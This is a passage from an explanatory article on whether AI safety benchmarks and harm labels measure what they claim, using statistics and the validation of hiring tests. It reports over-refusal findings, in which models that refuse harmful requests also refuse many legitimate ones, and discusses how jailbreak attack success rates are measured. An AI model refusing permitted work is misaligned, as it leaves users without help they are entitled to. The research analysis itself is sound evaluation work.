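The refusal factor is the best supported. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both contain harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more harmful requests thus tend to refuse more of these harmless ones too.

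Newer models show the same pattern. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on prompts about biological research and scored them with Youden's *J*, which is the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate ones it refuses. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 93% of legitimate ones has a *J* of only 0.02. Kimi K2.6 refused most often of all the models tested, but its *J* was close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher *J*.

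The other two factors are harder to interpret because each rests on only two benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, yet it grouped with TruthfulQA. AdvBench contains direct harmful requests much like HarmBench's standard ones, but it grouped with Health-ORSC. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for set phrases, so "contextual harm" may partly reflect which models use those phrases. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the factor names only summarise the groupings, and they cannot decide whether there are two factors or three.

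They treated HarmBench as a single scale, which seems to conflict with the audit. But they used only 296 of its requests, apparently leaving out the copyright ones, and the audit found that one dimension describes the non-copyright requests almost as well as two.

### Separating the concept from the scoring format

Benchmarks may produce similar rankings because they measure the same concept or because they use the same method. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to tell these explanations apart. Researchers measure several traits with each of several methods, then compare the correlations between all pairs of measurements.

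Suppose the company tests many models for refusal and bias, measuring both with multiple-choice questions and with free answers that a language model judges. The table gives two invented sets of correlations between the scores.

| Pair of tests | If the concept matters most | If the format matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (multiple choice) and refusal (free answers) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Refusal (multiple choice) and bias (multiple choice) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
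| Refusal (multiple choice) and bias (free answers) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the first set, the two refusal tests agree despite their different formats, which is convergent evidence that they measure refusal. They also agree more with each other than with bias tests, which is discriminant evidence. In the second set, a model's refusal score depends mainly on how it handles multiple-choice questions.

Existing benchmarks rarely form such a complete grid, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped benchmarks with similar stated aims under a shared concept, such as refusal, bias or reasoning. They then correlated the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks and compared same-concept pairs with different-concept pairs. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended too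 much on how models formatted their answers, which left 48. For 37 of these, they could also compare results item by item.

Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked models fairly consistently, but for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks of the same safety concept were near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues found similar results when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so the problem is not confined to old models.

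A weak correlation between two bias benchmarks means that the company can't assume a chatbot that does well on one will do well on another. It does not prove that either benchmark is bad, because their makers may mean different things by "bias". Some safety benchmarks do agree, such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which have a correlation of 0.89.

Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks' rankings correlate, based on whether the benchmarks share a concept and whether they share a format (multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference, or free answers judged by a model). Format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for concept.

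This result is weaker evidence about safety benchmarks than it seems. The regression covered only reasoning, comprehension and refusal. According to the list of benchmarks, only the refusal tests use a language model to judge answers, and all of them do except one multiple-choice test from SG-Bench. This makes it hard to tell whether the model-judged tests resemble one another because of the judge or because they all measure refusal. The SG-Bench test did rank models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests, but it is only one test.

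The comparison of bias benchmarks comes closer to Campbell and Fiske's grid, because several of them measure both gender and racial bias. Desai and colleagues found that a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed better than two gender tests from different benchmarks. A model's result depended more on how the benchmark was built than on which group it concerned. If "gender bias" were one property of a model, the two gender tests should have agreed better.

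### A bias score that follows reasoning

Some benchmarks seem to measure a different concept from the one in their name. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, has questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym, so who is strong? The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at detecting missing information.

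Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlates more strongly, on average, with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). As models get better at reasoning, their BBQ accuracy may therefore rise even if they rely on stereotypes as much as before on harder questions. The analysis did not control for general ability, which affects scores on many benchmarks, so BBQ accuracy may track that ability rather than reasoning in particular. In either case, BBQ accuracy is a poor measure of bias for comparing an old model with a much more capable new one.

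The finding matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a model, and HELM Safety uses it to measure discrimination. Developers report BBQ's separate bias score less often.

Greater knowledge can also make a model look more biased. One test in the DecodingTrust benchmark has a model use details such as race, gender and education to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then penalises differences between groups. A model that knows more about existing inequality may predict larger differences and get a worse score. Results on this test followed knowledge benchmarks more closely than bias benchmarks. OR-Bench's over-refusal results, by contrast, clearly grouped with those of other over-refusal tests, so not every safety benchmark fails under this method.

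### Comparing attack success rates

Safety tests often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attacker got a model to comply. If a company's chatbot has a rate of 46% and a competitor's has 60%, the company may conclude that its own is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this conclusion is sound if two conditions hold. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare ("conceptual coherence"), and they must estimate them accurately ("measurement validity").

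Conceptual coherence requires the tester to specify what counts as success, which harmful goals are of interest, what the attacker can do, and how to combine several attempts. The last of these is easy to overlook. One published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 gave the first method 392 chances to succeed on each request and the second only one, so the first method's higher success rate (0.89 against 0.31) does not by itself show that it is the better attack. If a model complies with a request only 1% of the time, an attacker with 392 chances has a 98% probability of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, repeating each one 50 times with highly random output, and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

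The attacker's abilities can also change the ranking. In Kaiyom and colleagues' results, GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on the plain HarmBench prompts (0.90 versus 0.85), but lower with the text meant to get around safeguards (0.60 versus 0.77). Which model is safer depends on whether the company expects users to try this.

Prompts can make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on such prompts may mean that the model correctly answered legitimate questions.

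It can also fail because of the judge. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of successes the judge recognises) × *α* + (share of failures it counts as successes) × (1 − *α*).

Both shares may vary between chatbots. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet the measured rates differ by 14 percentage points. The table adds error rates that produce this result.

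| | Company's chatbot | Competitor's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successes the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The company's whole advantage comes from the judge's errors. Using the same judge for both chatbots does not prevent this, even if it is equally accurate on both. The risk is greater with newer models, because they may refuse in ways the judge's makers did not anticipate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. They recommend measuring and reporting a judge's errors separately for each system.

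### What a composite score can support

A defender of HarmBench's total could object that a score need not measure one thing to be useful. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which sums up a newborn's condition by adding points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. These signs reflect different parts of the body and need not rise and fall together, but nobody rejects the total for that reason. By the same reasoning, a safety score could combine refusal, truthfulness and bias because all three matter, even if no single property of a model causes them.

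The objection is sound. The audit's finding of three factors in HarmBench undermines the claim that its total measures a tendency to refuse, but not every use of the total. Some evidence suggests that composites can be useful. In *SSP-Bench*, scores on individual refusal tests correlated between −0.06 and 0.68 with results on a new set of generated prompts, while the average of the tests correlated at 0.73. That makes the average a reasonable way to predict how models will do on another refusal test, but it is not evidence that the average predicts harm to users.

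But a composite has to be justified differently from a measure of one construct. Its makers have to justify which parts they included and how much each counts. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests because Mazeika and colleagues wrote 100 of them, not because anyone estimated that copyright violations account for a quarter of the harm. Models A and B in the earlier example tie at 320 passes, but A would lead 295 to 280 if each copyright request counted half as much. Neither result is wrong, but each depends on a judgement about how serious copyright violations are.

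Plain pass rates ignore severity. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

A composite score can also be consistent without summarising safety well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, each scored so that higher is better. A 25-item test predicted the composite's ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed composite is a better measure of strictness, but a company looking for a safe and helpful chatbot should prefer the original, which penalises needless refusals. The company still has to decide how many needless refusals it would accept to prevent one harm.

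With a well-justified composite, the company can say that its chatbot passed more of a stated, weighted mix of tests than a competitor's. If the composite has predicted complaints or harmful incidents for other chatbots, the company can also use it to decide which models need closer inspection. It cannot use the composite to claim that its chatbot is better at refusing requests about weapons, that a new training method made it more inclined to refuse, or that two models with equal composite scores are equally safe for a particular use.

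Those claims need separate scores, which are less precise because each is based on fewer requests. HarmBench has 56 requests about chemical and biological harm. If a model passes 90% of them, the 95% margin of error is about eight points, compared with about three for all 398 requests. A company choosing a model for a chemistry laboratory would therefore need more requests of that kind before it could rely on a difference of a few points.

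## How to check a label before reusing it

The company in the forum example can't run a full validation study every time it reuses a label. Employers have the same problem with hiring tests. A firm that wants to select clerks with a test that worked well elsewhere has to decide whether to trust the existing evidence or study its own clerks first.

### When employers can rely on existing evidence

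Psychologists often validate a hiring test by correlating scores with job performance. These correlations varied widely between studies, even for similar tests and jobs, so personnel psychologists traditionally concluded that a test's validity depends on the workplace. That would mean every employer has to validate the test in its own workplace.

Schmidt and Hunter challenged this view in 1977, proposing that the variation might come from statistical artefacts, such as chance error in small samples. Suppose a test's true correlation with performance is 0.30 in every workplace. About 95% of studies with 50 employees will find a correlation between 0.02 and 0.53, and more than four in ten will find no statistically significant relationship. Employers who compare these results could easily think the test works in some workplaces and fails in others.

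Their approach became known as validity generalization. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) describe it as a type of meta-analysis that determines whether a test predicts job performance regardless of setting. The analyst pools earlier studies and estimates how much their results would vary because of artefacts alone. Suppose 40 studies of 50 employees each found an average correlation of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.13. Removing that part leaves a standard deviation of about 0.07 for the true correlations, so nearly all of them should be above 0.15. An employer who is satisfied with 0.15 can use the test without a new study. If the remaining spread is too wide, the employer needs a local study and can combine its result with the earlier ones.

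Schmidt (1993) wrote that a small local study can't accurately measure a test's validity in one workplace, and that a significance test doesn't solve this problem.

Critics of validity generalization point out that a pooled analysis can miss real differences between workplaces, particularly if it covers few studies. The results also depend on statistical corrections. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for the narrow range of scores among people already hired. Their revised estimate of the validity of general cognitive ability tests was 0.31, down from 0.51.

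The method is hard to apply to safety labels because few studies have checked whether a label predicts any external outcome. The documented differences between settings are also too large to be due to chance. For example, when researchers translated German tweets into English, the median Perspective score fell about tenfold. A company reusing a safety label therefore has less reason than an employer to assume that validity is the same everywhere.

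### Conditions for borrowing a study

The US government's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, require evidence of validity when a hiring procedure disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or ethnic group. An employer can rely on another organisation's study of how well a test predicts performance if it meets three conditions. The table adapts these conditions to safety labels.

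| Condition for a hiring test | Equivalent for a safety label |
|---|---|
| Existing studies clearly show that the test is valid | Evidence beyond annotator agreement supports the label in the source setting |
| Analyses of both jobs show that employees do substantially the same major work | Samples from both settings show similar texts, and the label supports a similar decision |
| The studies examine fairness for each group that is a significant part of the employer's labour market | The studies report error rates for each language, dialect and group that is common in the target setting |

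Even then, the employer can't rely on the study if another difference is likely to affect validity significantly. The guidelines also rule out several substitutes for evidence, including a test's name, its reputation and how often people use it. By that standard, neither Perspective's popularity nor the word "harmless" in a preference dataset's name would have counted as evidence of validity.

The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014, also require evidence for the specified use of a test. A user is responsible for justifying any unvalidated use, "collecting new evidence if necessary", in the wording quoted by the California State Personnel Board. The Standards accept validity generalization as one source of evidence, so a new use does not always require a new study.

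The Uniform Guidelines are losing their legal force. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that their framework is inconsistent with federal discrimination law, and the government's personnel office has since removed them from its own rules. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, planned to rescind its part in November 2026, effective January 2027. The legal dispute is about what employers have to prove, so the Guidelines' conditions for borrowing a study are still a useful checklist.

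### A procedure for safety labels

A company can check a label in six steps:

1. Write down the new claim, including the definition, the texts it covers, whose reactions count and the decision it will support.
2. List what has changed since annotators made the label, and which parts of the old evidence each change undermines.
3. Have people label a random sample from the target setting under the new definition, without seeing the old labels or the classifier's scores.
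4. Test for invariance if two groups have labelled the same texts, or if the form has enough questions to match texts on.
5. Estimate the error rates again and choose a new threshold.
6. Decide whether to reuse the label, correct it, restrict it or relabel the texts.

For the first step, *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan et al.) recommends a thought experiment called the Oracle Test. The company imagines a classifier that predicts every forum label perfectly and asks what would still worry it. If the chatbot could politely recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, a perfect forum classifier would not catch this because the answer isn't rude, so the company needs a different label for that risk.

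The second step should cover the texts' format as well as their content. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its published documentation doesn't mention. This rarely matters for short comments. But if the company had used Perspective to filter web pages without splitting them up, a page with a harmless opening paragraph could have passed the filter regardless of what the rest contained.

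### Correcting an estimated harm rate

Suppose the company wants to publish the share of its chatbot's answers that are harmful, and its classifier flags 8% of them. Some flags are false alarms, and the classifier misses some harmful answers. If the company knows how often each error occurs, it can rearrange the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use for attack success rates:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

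The result depends heavily on where the figures for sensitivity (harmful answers flagged) and specificity (harmless answers left alone) come from.

| Source of the error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | 0.90 | 0.95 | 3.5% |
| The chatbot's answers | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0% |

With a specificity of 0.92, the classifier wrongly flags 8% of harmless answers, so false alarms alone could explain every flag. Sensitivity has no effect on this result because the numerator is zero. When harm is rare, a small error in specificity usually matters much more than a large error in sensitivity.

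The estimate of zero is also uncertain. If the company measured specificity on 500 harmless answers, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. The true specificity could therefore be as high as 0.944, which would imply a harm rate of 3.7%, so the company can't rule out the 3.5% it got from the forum's error rates. Schmidt described the same problem in hiring, where a local study can be too small to improve on borrowed evidence. With 10,000 harmless answers, the upper limit on the harm rate would fall to about 0.9%.

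The formula sometimes shows that the error rates are wrong. If the classifier flagged only 4% of answers, the forum's specificity would give a harm rate of −1.2%. Chance might explain a slightly negative result in a small sample, but in a large one it means the forum's error rates don't apply to the chatbot.

The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same throughout the target setting. If the classifier makes more errors in German than in English, the company should correct the rate in each language separately and weight each result by that language's share of the answers. Even a correct overall rate doesn't show which of the flagged answers are harmful.

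### Predicting error rates from the source setting

The company might be able to work out its target error rates without measuring them directly. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of causal transportability for determining when evidence from one setting, combined with some observations from another, is enough to calculate a result for the second.

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of crude insults and 45% of coded ones. On the forum, 90% of harmful comments are crude, so its overall sensitivity is 0.90. Among the chatbot's harmful answers, half are crude and half are coded. If only the mix has changed, sensitivity in the target setting is

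0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70.

The calculation needs three assumptions. First, the classifier must catch each type of insult as often in the chatbot's answers as on the forum. If the chatbot's coded insults are newer than the forum's and the classifier catches only 20% of them, the true sensitivity is about 0.58. Second, every type found in the answers must also have appeared on the forum, or there is no rate to carry over. Third, the company must know the mix of insult types in the chatbot's harmful answers, which it can learn only by finding and sorting a representative sample of them.

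Pearl and Bareinboim represent these assumptions in a causal diagram that marks which mechanisms differ between the settings. The diagram makes the assumptions explicit, but drawing it requires knowing the settings well. It doesn't help when the label's definition no longer fits, because the forum data then contain no information about how the classifier handles the new kind of harm.

### Labelling a random sample

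The most direct check is to have people label some of the chatbot's answers. Suppose the classifier flags 8% of the company's 100,000 answers, and annotators label a random sample of 1,000 under the new definition.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 911 |

People find 25 harmful answers, so the estimated harm rate is 2.5%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. This estimate doesn't use the classifier.

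The company can learn more by having the same annotators label the sample again under the forum's old definition. Suppose they mark 40 answers as toxic, including 20 of the 25 harmful ones. A classifier that reproduced the forum's labels perfectly would then miss 5 harmful answers and flag 20 harmless ones. The real classifier wrongly flags 64, so at least 44 of its false alarms are errors under either definition. Better training on forum labels might remove those 44, but it would not fix the mismatch between the definitions.

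A random sample is less useful for measuring sensitivity when harm is rare. If the sample contained 10 harmful answers and the classifier caught 7, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. The company can improve the estimate by labelling extra flagged answers and extra answers just below the threshold. It then has to give less weight to answers that were more likely to be selected, or harm will appear more common than it is.

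The company can also use the sample to set a new threshold. If it considers a missed harmful answer 20 times as bad as a blocked harmless one, it should block an answer when the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If people find that 5% of answers scoring around 0.6 are harmful, and the share rises with the score, the threshold should be about 0.6, whatever that score meant on the forum. The company should measure the error rates on answers it did not use to choose the threshold, because a threshold tuned to one sample usually performs worse on others.

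### Combining human and automatic labels

Human labels are expensive, and the company already has automatic labels for all 100,000 answers. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average automatic label on all texts + average of (human label − automatic label) on the relabelled sample.

The classifier flags 8.0% of all the answers. In the random sample, it flags 8.2%, while people find 2.5% harmful, a difference of −5.7 points. Adding this difference to the 8.0% gives a combined estimate of 2.3%.

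In this case the method makes the estimate less precise. The estimate's uncertainty depends mostly on how often people and the classifier disagree, and they disagree on 71 of the 1,000 answers. The margin of error is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the human labels alone. A later version of the method weights the automatic labels by how useful they are. Here the best weight is about 0.2, which lowers the margin only to about 0.9 points.

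Prediction-powered inference is more helpful when harm is common and the classifier is accurate. Suppose people label 400 of 1,000 forum comments toxic, and the classifier disagrees with them on 50. An estimate of the toxic share from the human labels alone has a margin of error of about 3.0 points, and adding the classifier's labels reduces it to about 1.4. Without the classifier, the company would need nearly five times as many human labels for the same precision.

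The sample that people relabel still has to be random. If they checked only answers that users had complained about, the average difference between their labels and the automatic ones would describe those answers and not the whole set. A language model can supply the automatic labels without passing the tests for replacing human annotators, because the human-labelled sample corrects its average error.

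Neither this method nor the earlier formula can correct a wrong definition in the new human labels. Suppose the company tells annotators to mark only insulting answers, and they find 25 in 1,000. If only 10 of those would hurt a reader, and another 30 answers politely give dangerous advice, the true harm rate is 4%. More labels would narrow the margin of error around 2.5% and make the company more confident in the wrong estimate. The same happens if the annotators all misunderstand a dialect in the same way.

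To detect such mistakes, the company needs evidence that doesn't come from the same instructions. Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict one imperfect sign of the construct and checking whether the model also predicts others. The company could check whether a model trained on its new harm labels also predicts complaints, users abandoning the chatbot, and doctors' judgements of its medical advice. Each of these signs has its own faults, but if the model predicts none of them, the labels probably measure something other than harm.

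### Deciding what to do with the label

The company's decision depends on the kind of error it finds.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Error rates are acceptable for the new use, including in each important group | Reuse the label and monitor it with a control set |
| The label still ranks texts well, but its threshold or overall rate is wrong | Correct the threshold or the rate |
| The label works for some languages, groups or decisions only | Restrict it to those |
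| The label does not follow the new definition | Relabel the texts |

A label that is good enough for one use can be too poor for another. The company's classifier catches 18 of the 25 harmful answers, but only 22% of its flags are correct. That may be acceptable for choosing which answers a moderator reads. If the company automatically blocked every flagged answer, it would block more than three harmless answers for each harmful one. The Uniform Guidelines similarly warn that evidence for using a test as a pass/fail screen may not justify using it to rank applicants.

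Before accepting the error rates, the company has to choose how large a difference between groups it will tolerate. The guidelines generally treat a group's hiring rate as a sign of a problem if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. This rule would be too lenient for a filter. Suppose the filter keeps 95% of harmless posts by one group and 85% of those by another. The ratio is 0.89, well above four fifths, but the false alarm rate is three times as high for the second group (15% versus 5%). It is better to compare false alarm rates directly.

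The company also has to decide how long its evidence stays valid. Under the guidelines, a validity study has no fixed expiry date, but employers should consider changes in the job and the labour market. For a safety label, a new model, language or group of users is a better reason to repeat the check than the passing of a set period.

### What a reusable tool should provide

Many of these checks would take less work if the makers of labelling tools documented their tools better. Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective's failures to derive five technical requirements for a successor.

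| Requirement | What the tool should provide |
|---|---|
| Versions | A citable version of the model, dataset and metric behind each result |
| Scope | The construct it measures, the conditions under which it does so, and where the construct stops applying |
| Context | A way to enter who is speaking, who is the target and what came before, with a warning if this is missing |
| Uncertainty | A score that reflects how far people agree, instead of the model's confidence |
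| Languages | Separate test results for every language |

Researchers found that no available classifier meets both the version and scope requirements. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity from its training data and covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and the model name developers use always points to the latest version, so the model can change while its name stays the same.

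Hartmann and colleagues see guard models that accept a written policy, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, as progress in accounting for context, but object that users seldom track versions of their policies. A policy also mainly supplies a definition and doesn't show whether a slur came from an attacker or from a member of the targeted group.

A company can fix part of this itself by keeping a copy of a downloadable model, storing every version of its policy and recording which versions produced each label. Hartmann and colleagues point to the lm-evaluation-harness, open-source software for testing language models, as a working example. Its contributors raise a test's version number after any change that affects results, and record the date and reason. A version number makes a label traceable, but the company still has to check whether the label is valid for its own use.

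To tell an insult from a joke between friends, a tool needs context about both people and their earlier messages. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this information would increase the personal data held about the groups least able to bear the risk.

### Cost, exposure and imperfect labels

Checking a label takes much less time than replacing it. If five annotators spend a minute each on 1,000 answers, the check takes about 83 hours. Relabelling all 100,000 answers this way would take more than 8,000 hours. These figures leave out the time to write a definition and train annotators, which can be a large part of the work in a small study. Hartmann and colleagues did not estimate what a shared replacement for Perspective would cost.

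Reviewing harmful content can also hurt the people who do it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. In a random sample of 1,000 of the chatbot's answers, annotators would read about 25 harmful ones. In a sample of 1,000 flagged answers, they would read about 220, nearly nine times as many, but that sample would show much more clearly what the classifier catches. The company should therefore decide how precise an estimate it needs before choosing the sample, and let annotators skip texts or stop.

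Sharing results would reduce the expense and the exposure. The Uniform Guidelines encourage employers to carry out validity studies together, and require separate evidence from an employer only if its situation differs in a way likely to affect validity. Companies with similar chatbots could likewise share a labelled sample, and each would then need to check only the texts specific to its own users.

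Sometimes the company should use an imperfect label anyway. If it leaves a forum unmoderated until a better label is ready, readers will face abuse that even a poor classifier could have caught. Collecting new labels also wastes money if no plausible result would change the decision.

One way to judge whether a label is good enough is to ask how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the company wants to state that fewer than 5% of its chatbot's answers are harmful, and annotators found 2.5%. Ignoring sampling error, the statement would be false only if the annotators had missed at least half of the harmful answers. That is unlikely for open insults but quite possible for bad medical advice, so the company might limit the statement to insults until doctors have reviewed a sample.

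When a decision can't wait, the guidelines let an employer keep using a test that lacks full evidence if substantial evidence already supports it and a study to supply the rest is under way. This is a reasonable compromise, and a company could apply it to a moderation filter as long as people can appeal against the filter's decisions in the meantime. The company has less excuse for publishing a harm rate based on error rates from another setting, because it can usually wait until it has labelled a sample of its own.
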